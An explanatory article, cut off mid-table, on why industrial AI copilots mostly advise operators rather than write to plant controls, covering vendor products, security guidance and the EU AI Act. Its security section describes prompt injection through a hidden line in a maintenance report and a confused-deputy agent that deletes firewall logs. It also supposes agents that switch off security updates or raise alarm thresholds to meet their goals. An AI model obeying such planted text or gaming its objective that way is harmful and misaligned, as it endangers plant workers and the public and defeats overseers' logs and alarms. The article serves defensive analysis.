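# Why generative AI copilots in industrial plants advise operators but do not change the controls

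## What can a plant copilot read, recommend and change?

An industrial copilot is an assistant, built on a large language model, that answers questions, diagnoses problems and recommends actions to the people who run a plant or program its controls. It is the same kind of software as ChatGPT, but it also draws on the plant's own manuals, records and measurements. Vendors describe most copilots as advisory-only, meaning that the software reads plant data and makes suggestions, and a person carries out every change. Emerson's *What Is AI‑Assisted Operation in Power Plants?* places the AI in a layer beside the control loop rather than in it. The alternative is write access, the technical ability to change a value, a configuration or a program in a control system. These kinds of change are very different, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how a plant is controlled.

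### The layers of control around a heated tank

In a tank whose contents have to stay at 70 °C, a sensor measures the temperature and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with the setpoint, the 70 °C target, and works out how far to open a steam valve. The steam warms the liquid, the sensor measures again, and the loop repeats. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the US standards agency's handbook on computers that run physical equipment, gives cycle times for such loops from milliseconds to minutes. The equipment that runs them is called the basic process control system. In a large plant it is usually a distributed control system, a network of controllers covering the whole site. Smaller installations often use programmable logic controllers (PLCs), rugged industrial computers that each run a machine or a section.

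The operator supervises many loops like this one from a screen. She can change the setpoint, or switch the controller to manual and position the valve herself. She also responds when an alarm sounds, for example at 80 °C.

Many plants put advanced process control on top of the basic loops. This conventional optimising software usually contains a mathematical model of the process and handles several loops together. It might lower the tank temperature to 68 °C when equipment downstream has spare heat, but only within a range set by engineers, perhaps 65 to 75 °C. Washington University in St. Louis' *ChE 477 Lecture Notes* put these multivariable controllers in the middle of the hierarchy, below a real-time optimiser that searches for the most profitable operating point.

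The safety instrumented system is separate from all of this, with its own sensor, logic and shut-off valve. It cuts the steam at 90 °C whatever the ordinary controller is doing. NIST notes that the two systems are often independent, so that a failure in ordinary control does not disable the safety system, although some newer designs let them exchange data. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, distinguishes trips, which act once the process has passed a set limit, from interlocks, which block actions that could create a hazard, such as switching on the heater in an empty tank.

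Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511* (2017) reproduces a diagram from the process industry's standard for safety instrumented systems. It shows these defences as layers around the process, with mechanical protection and emergency response further out. A bad setpoint can hurt someone only if the alarm, the operator and the trip all fail, but each of them can. HSE does not let a plant claim fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours (about eleven years) for an ordinary control system, and it typically assumes that an operator fails to take the right action one time in ten. It also expects designers to allow for the extra demands that ordinary control failures place on the safety system, so having a trip at 90 °C does not justify careless writes below that temperature.

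### What the language model adds

A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. It has no information about the tank's current state unless other software fetches it and puts it into the prompt. Suppose the operator asks why the tank keeps overshooting its target. The copilot's software retrieves the temperature trend, the valve's maintenance record and a page of the manual, and the model uses them to generate an answer that the valve may be sticking and someone should check it.

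A copilot depends heavily on the plant information in its prompt. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) describes a copilot for PLC programmers that searches an index of the plant's signal lists, labels, module configuration and existing programs. These documents were not enough for the demonstration machine, which sorts coloured metal discs, so the developers also had to explain in words where the disc magazines stood and which way the belt ran. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) went further, giving an agent for an air-handling plant in Korea about 45,000 characters of description, including known sensor faults, how one unit affects another, and lessons from the operating journal.

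A copilot also needs live readings to judge whether a command is safe. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) studied this in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, using a mixing tank much like the one above. Switching the heater on is safe at 40 °C but unsafe at 92 °C, and opening the inlet valve is fine when the tank is half full but wrong when it is 96 percent full. They tested four language models on fifteen such pairs, from three machines, and gave credit only when a model judged both halves of a pair correctly. Without the machine's current state, the two halves looked identical, so no model could reliably get both right, even with the safety rules in the prompt. With the state included, the best model got thirteen pairs right and the worst got none. The test is small, they wrote most of the rules themselves, and the largest model had only 24 billion parameters, so the scores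 are a weak guide to how a current commercial model would do. But even a better model would need the readings to tell the two halves of a pair apart.

So far the model has produced only advice. To change something, it needs a tool, which is a function that developers describe to the model and connect to other software. With a tool for setpoints, the model can write a structured command that names the tank's temperature setpoint and the value 72. This command is still text, and an ordinary program reads it and either passes it to the control system or refuses it. Whether a copilot can change the controls therefore depends on the software its developers have connected to it, and developers differ in how many safeguards they put between the model and the controller. Taukoor and colleagues cite a system that changes values on a spray-coating machine with no safety check between the two. *From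 Detection to Action* (2026), by contrast, uses language-model agents to plan recovery from faults and leaves regulatory control and safety validation to conventional software.

### Five kinds of write

The table uses the heated tank, which has a normal band of 65 to 75 °C, an alarm at 80 °C and a trip at 90 °C. The speeds are typical; a small tank heats faster than a large one.

| What changes | Example of an error | How fast it takes effect | What undoing it takes |
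|---|---|---|---|
| Setpoint inside fixed limits | 70 °C becomes 75 °C | The valve responds within a cycle or so, the liquid over minutes | Entering the old value; product already overheated stays that way |
| Controller tuning | The valve moves ten times too far per degree | Often not until the next disturbance, then quickly | Restoring the old parameters, if there is a record of them |
| Alarm settings | The alarm moves from 80 °C to 95 °C | No effect until the tank gets too hot | Entering the old value, once someone notices |
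| Control logic | A new program mishandles a low tank level | At once, or whenever the faulty part first runs | Loading the old program, perhaps with a stop |
| Safety functions | The trip moves from 90 °C to 110 °C | No effect until an emergency | A formal change and a test; after an accident, nothing helps |

Setpoints are the mildest case, and the reason is the limits. If the software will accept nothing outside 65 to 75 °C, the worst number a copilot can send still leaves the target below the alarm. That argument only works if every value in the band is acceptable in every state of the plant, which engineers have to establish beforehand. Some processes are also less forgiving than a tank. ISA, the automation engineers' society, gives the formula for a common type of chlorine dosing controller in water treatment:

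feed rate = flow pace rate × trim controller output

The first term depends on the dose the operator has set. The second is a correction, which the controller calculates from the difference between the target and measured chlorine levels. If the operator doubles the dose, the feed rate doubles immediately, but the correction has to wait for a measurement. She can restore the old dose in seconds, but she can't recover water that has already left the plant. Setting the dose too low is no better, because even short periods of poor chlorination can put public health at serious risk, according to *A1.8 Chlorination as an example of a critical control point* from NHMRC, Australia's health research council.

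Tuning errors are harder to spot. Suppose the controller opens the steam valve by 2 percentage points for each degree the tank is too cold, so a shortfall of 5 degrees opens it by 10 points. If someone changes the 2 to 20, the same shortfall takes the valve from shut to fully open, and the temperature overshoots and may start to swing. While the temperature holds steady at 70 °C, the change has no visible effect. If the swings begin the next day, the person looking for the cause may not connect them with the change.

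Changing an alarm setting can be dangerous even though it moves nothing in the process. In the table's example, the alarm sits above the trip, so the operator gets no warning before the steam cuts out. NIST lists unauthorised changes to commands or alarm thresholds among the incidents that could damage equipment or endanger life. Some alarms are formally part of the plant's protection. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, an alarm and the operator's response to it count as a low-integrity safety function if the plant relies on them to cut a risk by a factor of up to ten. Above ten, they count as a safety instrumented system. A copilot with permission to edit nuisance alarms could therefore be changing safety functions, unless someone has first identified which alarms belong to them.

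Writing control logic and loading it are separate steps. *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025) reports that ABB's tool generated 98.6% of the correct connections in its test cases from written requirements. That leaves roughly one connection in seventy for an engineer to find before the program is loaded. A key switch can also block loading physically, and NIST advises plants to keep the keys on PLCs and safety systems in the "Run" position except during programming. Reloading the old program may not fully undo a change. In the disc-sorting demonstration, the engineer chose to clear the controller's stored states when loading new code, and reloading the old code would not restore them. NIST also notes that owners of continuous processes that cannot simply stop and start have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead.

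Writes to safety functions combine the worst features of the other four kinds. A trip that someone has disabled or set too high looks normal until the plant needs it, and only a proof test will reveal the fault sooner. A trip set too low shuts the plant down at once, which is expensive but obvious. HSE expects plants to prevent unauthorised modifications, to have competent people design and carry out authorised ones, and to verify afterwards that the function still works. It also asks for authorisation and records for temporary overrides. The competence duties in IEC 61511 apply most directly to this kind of write.

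### Who carries out the change

Copilots also differ in who makes the change. With advice, the copilot suggests 68 °C and the operator types 68 into the control system. With a confirmed change, the copilot prepares the command, the operator presses a button to accept it, and software writes the value to the control system. In a closed loop, the software writes 68 °C and may write 69 °C ten minutes later, without anyone approving either change.

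The first two can feel almost the same to an operator, but they are technically very different because a confirmed change needs a working connection from the copilot's software to the controls. That connection remains even if the confirmation step has a bug or an attacker bypasses it. An advisory-only copilot has no such connection, though it can still persuade someone to do the wrong thing. An operator who types "warm it up a little" falls between the three categories. She has ordered a change, but unless the software shows her the command before sending it, she has not approved the exact value.

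Who makes a change and what gets changed are independent choices. Kersting and Benndorf let their copilot give text-only advice, then display code, then compile it when the engineer asks, and finally load it onto the PLC after explicit confirmation. That last step is a confirmed change to control logic, one of the more serious types of change in the table. Joo and Kim closed the loop, but only for setpoints and only through a guard layer, a fixed program, independent of the model, that checks every command. The program checks whether the setpoint is on the list for that run, whether the value is in range and whether a person has recently made a change. It then applies limits on the size of each step, the total change per hour and overall, and the time between changes. If the command passes, the program writes the value and reads it back. It records refused commands too.

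Closed-loop control is not new. In the distributed control systems that NIST describes, a supervisory controller routinely sends setpoints to the controllers below it, and advanced process control does the same with a more elaborate calculation. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cyber agency CISA wrote with domestic and foreign partners, even classifies ordinary PLC logic and some safety instrumented systems as AI that does not learn, and by that definition AI has been opening and closing valves for decades.

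Some of the caution about letting generative models control plants is older than the models themselves. HSE guidance written long before copilots treats expert systems as operator support and calls their use for direct control "novel", requiring an adequate risk assessment. The most useful comparison is with advanced process control software, which can move only listed variables within set limits, using calculations that engineers can inspect. A guard layer can hold a language model to the same variables and limits, but it does not let anyone inspect how the model chose a value within them.

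## What have vendors and plant operators said and shipped?

The control-room copilots from Emerson, Honeywell and ABB all work by giving advice. Emerson is the most explicit, telling customers that AI does not directly control plant operations. Honeywell treats advice as a step toward more autonomous plants. ABB says its copilot answers questions and makes recommendations, but gives no rule about the controls. Schneider Electric has gone further, announcing in October 2026 agents that may start corrective actions themselves.

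These descriptions come mostly from press releases and product pages, which are decent evidence of what a company will promise its customers but much weaker evidence of how its engineers connected the software. An "advisory" product may have no connection to the controls, or it may have one that the vendor ships switched off. The difference matters for security because an attacker may be able to switch on a disabled connection.

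### Assistants for the control room

Emerson introduced the Ovation Virtual Advisor in July 2025 as an addition to Ovation, its control system for power stations and water utilities. According to Emerson's *Ovation Virtual Advisor Brings Trusted Industrial AI to Power and Water Operations* (2025), the advisor reads live operating conditions, configuration data and the system's history, and customers can add their own procedures and notes. It runs on a server that Emerson supplies, inside the customer's security boundary.

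Operators and engineers can ask the advisor questions in ordinary language. It also monitors the control system unprompted, mostly checking the health of the computers, including processor load, memory, disk space and missing software patches. When a reading crosses its threshold, the advisor lists possible causes and suggests a fix. Freeing up space on a workstation doesn't involve a setpoint, so the customer loses very little when this part of the product can only give advice.

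One of Emerson's two reasons for the limit is that control should stay deterministic, meaning that the fixed logic in the controllers should keep producing the same output from the same inputs. That is a good reason not to replace the heated tank's temperature controller with a language model. It doesn't obviously rule out letting a copilot change the setpoint from 70 to 71 °C, because the controller would run the same logic with the new number, just as it does when an operator types it. Emerson also claims that running the AI locally "ensures deterministic behavior", but running a model locally doesn't guarantee that it will give the same answer twice. If the claim were true of the model's answers, it would undercut the argument for keeping the model away from the controls.

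The other reason is risk. In a 2026 Emerson blog post, *Industrial AI Is Improving Operator Decision‑Making Without Taking Control*, Todd Walden writes that taking control away from operators "introduces unnecessary risk". He doesn't say what the risk is or give a case where it led to harm, so the post states a policy more than it argues for one. The policy doesn't look permanent, since Walden calls fully autonomous operation a longer-term goal.

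Emerson also tells users that they remain responsible for reviewing and validating what the advisor generates. That only makes sense while a person decides whether to apply each answer to the plant, because nobody could review every control change made by a closed loop that runs all night.

A year after the advisor, Emerson (2026) announced five Ovation AI Agents, due in the autumn, with 28 more planned. They run in the background and don't need to be asked a question. During a steam turbine start-up, one agent can find what has stalled the sequence and recommend what to do. Another ranks the alarms when hundreds arrive at once, and two more look for failing equipment and the root causes of faults. The fifth looks for control loops that oscillate or respond badly and sends its findings to engineers for review.

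Emerson describes the agents as "taking action with human approval", which could mean that operators carry out the agents' advice themselves, or that software sends a change to the controls once an operator confirms it. Emerson's assurance that operators "retain full control" fits both readings. The company also plans to demonstrate a tool that lets customers build their own agents, so whether agents can send changes to the controls may differ from plant to plant.

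Honeywell's equivalent is the Experion Operations Assistant, which went on sale in March after pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies (Honeywell, 2026). It combines historical data with live readings from Honeywell's distributed control system. According to Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026), it uses language models to warn operators of problems, and in the pilots the warnings came minutes before the alarm would have sounded. Control Global's *AI assistant accelerates operator expertise* describes a display with a watchlist of processes and their history, and a "runway" along the bottom showing what is likely to happen over the next few hours.

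In its brochure, Honeywell pairs the recommended actions with digital versions of the plant's standard operating procedures. The operator takes the corrective action, and she can check each recommendation against a procedure she already knows, which is harder with free-form advice.

Honeywell talks more about future autonomy than about what its assistant must not do. When it announced its work with Chevron, Honeywell (2024) described the new products as part of companies' "journey to autonomous operations". A year later, Honeywell (2025) presented the TotalEnergies pilot as an opportunity to increase operational autonomy. Emerson also expects autonomy eventually, but it states the present limit more firmly.

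ABB's Genix Copilot is further from the control room. It draws on shop-floor data, business systems and documents, and uses Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service with models such as GPT-4. One version helps maintenance teams predict failures, another helps customers install and troubleshoot ABB's instruments, and a third tracks energy use and emissions. ABB doesn't describe any way for the copilot to change the controls, but doesn't rule it out. The question hardly comes up for these jobs because they end in a repair order, a checklist or a report.

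ControlRooms, a smaller American company, launched four agents for chemical and energy plants in September 2026. The first detects unusual patterns across thousands of instruments, and the second suggests remedies. The other two record operators' observations and draft the summary for the next shift. As ControlRooms describes them, none writes to the controls. Its chief executive, Monte Zweben, argues that general-purpose agents fail because they lack real-time process context, which agrees with what Taukoor and colleagues found about live readings. This is a reason to give agents more data, but it doesn't settle whether agents that have the data should act on it.

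*Pairing industrial AI autonomy and human control* (MIT Technology Review Insights, 2026) presents the views of AVEVA, the industrial software company that paid for it. The magazine's editorial staff did not write the article. It describes a "living digital twin", a computer model of a plant that combines engineering data with live readings and can also intervene through the control system. Even so, Rob McGreevy, AVEVA's chief product officer, expects AI to mostly advise operators for the foreseeable future, with full autonomy only for narrow, highly repetitive tasks. His main reason is that the technology needs more testing and validation, a concern that good enough test results would resolve.

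McGreevy also draws an analogy with SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the systems that utilities use to run equipment spread over a wide area. "Supervisory means there's a human in the middle," he says. This argument is shakier, because the supervisory controllers in a distributed control system send setpoints with no human in the middle. The article's own forecast is that workers will spend less time approving routine actions one by one and more time defining acceptable operating limits. That doesn't fit the analogy very well either, because it sounds like a closed loop with a guard layer.

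### Copilots that write controller code

"Advisory" is a poor description of an engineering copilot, because it writes the programs that controllers run. Loading that code changes the control logic, so the important limits are who may load it and who must read it first.

Rockwell Automation's product documentation, *FactoryTalk Design Studio Copilot*, lists many things the software can do before a program is loaded onto a controller. An engineer can ask it to create a program and write a routine in either ladder diagram, a graphical language that resembles relay wiring, or structured text, which looks more like ordinary code. She can then have it rename the signals, assign the program to a controller and schedule it to run. Once someone has switched on its access to the project, the copilot makes these edits itself and can undo them on request.

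After editing the project by hand, a user has to send an update command, or the copilot may give wrong answers based on an outdated version of the project. The copilot also uses only the ten most recent prompts in a chat, or five on the basic licence, so it can lose a requirement given early in a long session.

Rockwell warns that the copilot may display inaccurate information and sends users to the online help to check it. The only firm limit is that the copilot can explain safety-related code and device configuration but can't modify them. Rockwell gives no reason for this limit, which presumably covers only what an engineer has marked as safety-related. If so, the copilot would treat an alarm in the ordinary logic like any other code, even if the plant relies on that alarm for protection.

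Rockwell doesn't name a reviewer for ordinary logic, and none of its example commands loads a program into a controller. So the plant has to use its own management of change, the formal procedure for reviewing, approving and recording a change before making it.

In April, Schneider Electric (2026) described a more automated system developed with Microsoft. A coordinating program directs several AI agents, which make routine design decisions and validate the control logic. Schneider's platform can then simulate and deploy that logic. Schneider says production line changes that used to take weeks now take hours. It emphasises simulation and traceability as safeguards more than an engineer's approval.

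Simulation is a useful check, but it can reveal that a program mishandles a low tank level only if the simulation includes a low tank level. If AI agents both design and validate the program, they could misread the requirements in the same way at both stages. Kersting and Benndorf were more explicit about the engineer's role. In their disc-sorting demonstration, the copilot loaded code only after the engineer had confirmed it.

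### Agents that may act

Schneider Electric (2026) made the clearest break with the advisory limit in October 2026, when it announced three "Industrial AI Agents at the Edge" with the chipmaker NVIDIA and the computer company HPE. "At the edge" means the software runs on computers at or near the plant rather than in a distant data centre. One agent monitors the plant's operational technology (OT), and the other two deal with cybersecurity and energy use.

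Schneider describes every agent with one verb for advice and another for action. The trade magazine Chemical Processing reported that the agents "recommend or initiate" corrective actions, but neither it nor Schneider says who must approve an action. The last two columns of this table illustrate what the wording allows and are not examples from Schneider.

| Agent | What it may do besides recommending | Mild reading | Strong reading |
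|---|---|---|---|
| OT monitoring | Initiate corrective actions | Open a repair ticket for a failing server | Change a controller's configuration |
| Cybersecurity | Execute response measures | Block a suspicious login | Disconnect a controller from the network |
| Energy optimisation | Implement adjustments | Turn down the heating in an empty office | Change process setpoints |

The agents never write to the process controls on the mild readings, but on the strong readings they could change how the plant runs, perhaps without anyone approving each action, and the cybersecurity agent could leave an operator unable to see the tank's temperature. Schneider says the monitoring agent verifies whether its intervention "delivers the expected physical outcome". This favours a stronger reading, at least for that agent, because a repair ticket has no physical outcome of its own to verify.

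Schneider promises customers "full control of critical operations" and a single environment for managing the agents, which may let them require approval for some or all actions. But Schneider doesn't say which operations count as critical, so it's unclear how much control it is promising. A one-degree change to a setpoint might be routine in a warm-water tank and critical in a reactor.

CMPC, the Chilean pulp and paper producer that Schneider uses as its example, isn't running the agents yet. It has spent three years using Schneider's monitoring system to watch its control systems, servers, workstations and network switches. That experience is evidence that the system can spot a failing server in a working mill, but not yet that an agent would choose the right remedy.

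In November Schneider Electric (2026) announced a link between its automation software and Amazon's cloud services. Engineers can build AI with Amazon Bedrock, a service for generative models, and apply it through function blocks, which are reusable pieces of a control program that run on the factory floor. Schneider advertises a more direct path from data to action, and the engineer seems to decide how direct it is. She can connect a block's output to a display, so that the AI only gives advice, or to a setpoint, which gives the AI write access.

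Some announcements of autonomy may have nothing to do with language models. In its April release, Schneider reported more than 6,000 hours of stable autonomous operation at a green hydrogen project in India. The company credits its automation platform and doesn't say that the copilot sends the platform commands. Conventional control software can also run a process unattended, so the figure doesn't show that a language model was in control.

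Honeywell's white paper *End-to-End Autonomous Plant* describes combining advanced process control for steady running, plant-wide production optimisation and automatic equipment shutdown sequences. Plants used versions of these tools long before copilots. Honeywell promises that the combination will reduce human intervention, but also says that autonomous operation "does not seek to replace human direction". Both statements can be true if people set the goals and software carries them out, but then nobody approves each change.

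A newer Honeywell product, Experion Cognition, may bring AI closer to changing the controls. Magazine Industry USA's *Honeywell Launches Experion Cognition Platform* describes it as a control system platform that offers automated decision-making and both identifies and resolves abnormal conditions. Resolving a condition would normally mean changing something in the process. But "automated decision-making" could describe software that only decides which recommendation to show the operator, so the phrase doesn't establish that the AI can write to the controls.

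The magazine presents Experion Cognition as an answer to the retirement of experienced operators and engineers. Other vendors cite the same shortage when they sell tools that give advice. Emerson points to a shrinking pool of experienced staff in the power industry, and ControlRooms to the knowledge lost when veteran operators leave. *Schneider drives AI at US factory edge, EU industrial core* (Blackman, 2025) reported that Schneider aimed its copilot at factories short of workers and skills, to reduce mental strain and retain knowledge when people leave. Vendors evidently don't agree that help for short-staffed plants has to include write access.

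### What plant operators have said

The plant operators in these announcements speak as customers in vendors' press releases, where few would list their objections. Raphael Duflos, who manages TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery in Texas, said in Honeywell's release that the assistant could contribute to safer operations, less downtime and smaller product losses. He didn't discuss whether it should be able to act. Other customers are unnamed, so outsiders can't ask them what they let the software do. Emerson credits an early success to "another major utility", and ControlRooms cites a large profit forecast from one company.

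CMPC comes closest to taking a position on the limit. Matías Jory, a digital and process manager there, said in Schneider Electric's release that agents could help specialists investigate faults and act on them sooner, "while keeping people in control of critical decisions". His wording reserves only critical decisions for people, so agents could still make minor ones. Schneider uses almost the same phrase in its own part of the release, so it is hard to know how much of the position is CMPC's.

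Surveys cover more companies, but their questions are vaguer. MIT Technology Review Insights cites a 2026 Manufacturing Leadership Council survey in which 66% of manufacturers were using agentic AI in their operations or planned to, and 40% expected some degree of factory autonomy by 2030. It also cites a 2025 Deloitte survey in which 65% of executives ranked operational risk among their top concerns. An agent that drafts shift reports could count towards the 66%, so the figure doesn't show how many manufacturers would let an agent change a setpoint. Manufacturers are also a much broader group than the refineries, power stations and water utilities where a bad control change could endanger people outside the plant.

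## What do governments and regulators ask for?

The most direct official advice on AI in plants is voluntary security advice, which urges caution about letting AI control equipment but does not prohibit it. The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main duties for plant AI depend much more on whether the software protects people and equipment from harm than on whether it can write to the controls. Neither gives vendors a simple legal reason to keep copilots advisory-only, though the security advice gives them a good practical reason.

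### The December 2025 guidance

CISA published principles for AI in OT on 3 December 2025, jointly with the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. The principles are for owners and operators of critical infrastructure and mostly cover machine learning, language models and AI agents. In them, "safety" means physical safety, as distinct from cybersecurity.

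Their firmest advice is that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. AI may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions on its own, and it can hallucinate, or give a false answer that sounds right. For the heated tank, the advice clearly covers raising the trip from 90 °C to 110 °C. It's much harder to apply to a setpoint change from 70 to 71 °C, well below the alarm. Each plant has to work out for itself where safety decisions begin between those two cases.

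The agencies also worry about advice, warning that false information can lead decision makers into unsafe operating conditions or damage equipment. An operator who asks the copilot whether she can bypass the trip and follows its recommendation has relied on the model for most of the decision, even though she pressed the button herself.

The wording on control is softer. Plants should "limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop", because of safety concerns and delays. Delays matter for a basic control loop that runs every few milliseconds, but they matter little for the tank's setpoint, because the liquid takes minutes to respond. The safety concern is more general, because a problem can escalate before the operators know about it when AI directly influences control.

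The agencies limit AI writes but do not forbid them. They even give advice for AI that actively updates control logic, one of the riskier kinds of write, and suggest safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, and changes of state that bring a person back in. They also want every AI-enabled process to be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual control, and logs to record the AI's actions under its own identity. Joo and Kim's guard layer already does part of this.

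When an AI only makes recommendations, the agencies suggest putting them through the plant's existing change management process. That makes sense for a new alarm threshold or a tuning change, but it would be a lot of paperwork for a one-degree change that an operator can already make from her screen.

The agencies also write that "humans are responsible for functional safety", which IEC 61511 turns into duties of competence and sign-off. A person can be responsible for the controls without approving every write. Engineers are already responsible for a trip that cuts the steam automatically, and they can accept that responsibility because they have tested the trip and know what it will do. That kind of assurance is harder to get for AI. The agencies note that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires, that auditors may struggle to trace an AI decision,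 and that current international AI standards are mostly about office computing.

The agencies also describe language models as working further from the process than some vendors' products now do. The Purdue Model, a common way of arranging a plant's computers, runs from sensors and valves at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. The agencies say predictive machine-learning models typically work at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data exported from the plant. This describes common practice and is not a rule. Emerson's and Honeywell's assistants already read live data from the control system.

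A copilot that only gives advice still carries some of the risks the agencies list. Operators who lean on AI can miss safety information that the AI missed, and they can lose the skills they need to run the plant by hand. Having a human in the loop adds little protection if she doesn't check the AI's output. The agencies recommend training people to check it against other evidence, including separate temperature or vibration sensors and their own senses. They also want vendors to let plants switch AI features off, and to tell customers when they discover that an AI can give improper advice.

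The agencies state that the guidance imposes no requirements and that following it is voluntary. In its press release, the NSA (2025) summarised the advice more loosely, asking for a human in the loop on "critical decisions" and for plants to send data to a separate AI system "where appropriate". A vendor can fairly cite the guidance to support an advisory-only product, but not as a rule that requires one.

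### Why a model that reads documents is risky to connect

The agencies' advice on network design may restrict copilots more than their advice on human approval. CISA and its partners prefer systems that push data out of the plant network. A computer inside the network sends the tank's readings to a separate system, and the copilot reads them there. The copilot has no standing connection that would let it log in and fetch more. If the data has to reach the business network, the agencies recommend one-way transfer. They want to prevent the AI system from becoming a permanent route into the plant for an attacker.

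A strict one-way arrangement also rules out confirmed changes, because they need an inward connection to the controls. The operator would have to read "68 °C" on one screen and type it into another. The agencies only encourage this arrangement, so a plant could choose an inward connection for convenience, but it would then have to defend that connection.

The other part of the security argument is that a language model has no reliable way to tell which text contains instructions to follow and which is only information. A conventional controller receives a temperature as a number and can only use it as a number, but a language model receives almost everything as text, including the operator's question, a page of the manual and its developers' instructions. Prompt injection exploits this weakness by placing instructions in material that the model will process. The attacker doesn't need access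 to the copilot. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) explains that an outside source, such as a web search, can carry the instructions into the prompt.

Suppose a maintenance report on the tank's steam valve contains a hidden line telling the copilot to raise the temperature to 85 °C. If the copilot is advisory-only, it gives the operator a bad recommendation. She might notice that 85 °C is above the alarm threshold and ignore the recommendation, but she might not. If the copilot has write access and nothing checks its commands, it heats the tank without the attacker having to deceive the operator too.

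In a related problem, which security specialists call the "confused deputy", someone who lacks permission to do something gets a trusted program to do it for them. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a company gives an agent broad permissions so that it can install software updates. An insider asks it to install a patch and tidy up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. In a plant, a contractor who is allowed to edit maintenance records but not setpoints could similarly use a copilot to change a setpoint.

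An attacker could feed false measurements to advanced process control software, but couldn't influence it with written instructions, as they could a copilot. The software's long record of safe automatic setpoint changes is therefore weak evidence that a language model could make the same changes securely.

This argument is stronger against some kinds of write than others. A guard layer that accepts only 65 to 75 °C would refuse 85 °C whatever the model had read. It couldn't tell a legitimate 74 °C from one that an attacker wanted, which is another reason for engineers to check the whole band beforehand. Changes to control logic are harder to guard against because a program has no simple numerical range to check, so hostile instructions could do much more. Read-only access is also risky because a copilot that can read network diagrams and control logic holds information that the agencies consider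 highly valuable to attackers.

The December guidance gives no example of prompt injection causing damage in a plant. The case for read-only access rests on how language models process text. This justifies caution about an inward connection even without an example of an accident, but it is not enough to estimate how often such an attack would get past a well-built guard layer.

### Guidance on AI agents since then

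The Australian directorate and its partners in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published the agent guidance on 1 May 2026. It is stricter than the December document in one respect, because it says organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It also says organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. But the agencies wrote it mainly for IT, and they refer readers to the December principles for governing AI in OT.

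If applied to a plant anyway, the advice would allow some writes and exclude others. A one-degree change in a warm-water tank might count as low-risk. A change to the chlorine dose at a waterworks wouldn't, and neither would any change that affects a trip. Permission to change one setpoint within fixed limits is also neither broad nor unrestricted.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend giving agents little access at first, increasing it when evaluation supports doing so, and withdrawing it if the agent fails. This process can lead to write access, and it would serve no purpose if agents were permanently limited to giving advice. They also want people to approve important decisions and be able to interrupt the agent. They suggest separate roles for agents that read and agents that act, and say no agent should be able to change its own permissions.

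Some of these safeguards work less well on physical equipment than on computers. The agencies want people to be able to reverse an agent's actions, for instance, but that isn't always possible in a plant. They also warn of an agent that is meant to maximise a system's uptime and switches off security updates to avoid restarts. An agent meant to reduce alarms in a control room could similarly raise the alarm thresholds.

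In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) referred organisations back to the May guidance in a statement on agents in cyber defence. It suggested live monitoring, records of what agents do, and ways to halt them. These measures matter for products like Schneider's cybersecurity agent, which may carry out response measures itself.

### The EU AI Act's high-risk class

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, allows high-risk AI but sets requirements for it. A system can count as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI in certain regulated products, where the AI is the product or a safety component of it and an outside body must assess the product. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, including AI that serves as a safety component in managing and operating the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

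According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list in Annex III is exhaustive. It doesn't include oil refining, chemicals or paper, so an ordinary copilot in one of those plants would probably count as high-risk only through the product route. The rule is much more relevant to Emerson's customers in power and water.

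According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary of the draft by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the organisation using the AI must also be a "critical entity". Under the definition in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)829*, this means that a member state has identified it as one. The same copilot could therefore be high-risk in a large city's waterworks but not in a small town's, even if a dosing error would be equally dangerous to the people drinking the water.

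The Commission also reads "safety component" narrowly. McCann FitzGerald explains that the AI has to directly protect the infrastructure against physical harm or damage. It can do this by preventing or limiting harm, supervising another system that performs a safety function, or just detecting situations that may lead directly to harm. Software that only improves performance, efficiency or cost is not a safety component.

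### Does staying advisory keep a copilot out of the class?

In the draft, the European Commission takes the view that human involvement has no effect on whether a use belongs to Annex III, because it doesn't change what the system is for. If a utility relies on a copilot to detect dangerous pressure in a water main, the copilot performs a safety function even though an operator closes the valve.

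Article 6(3) exempts systems that do only minor tasks, such as preparing for an assessment that a person will make. The Commission accepts only general background as preparation, and considers a specific recommendation about the case in hand too influential. A copilot that finds the manual's page on sticking valves might therefore qualify, but giving specific advice, such as telling the operator to lower this tank to 68 °C, would disqualify it. McCann FitzGerald expects the exemption to matter little for infrastructure anyway, because a system that directly protects a water or power network does more than a minor task.

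The examples in the AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page from the Commission's help service, are less consistent.

| AI system | What happens with its output | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic monitoring | The system adjusts the traffic lights | Yes |
| Traffic flow analysis | People receive insights; the system triggers no changes directly | No |
| Water pressure sensor | The reading goes to a monitoring system | Yes |
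| Anomaly detection in an electricity grid | Supports decisions on critical functions such as shutdown | Yes |
| Outage warnings for an electricity grid | Operators decide whether to switch loads | No |
| Patrol robots in a heating plant | The robots detect problems but can't intervene | No |

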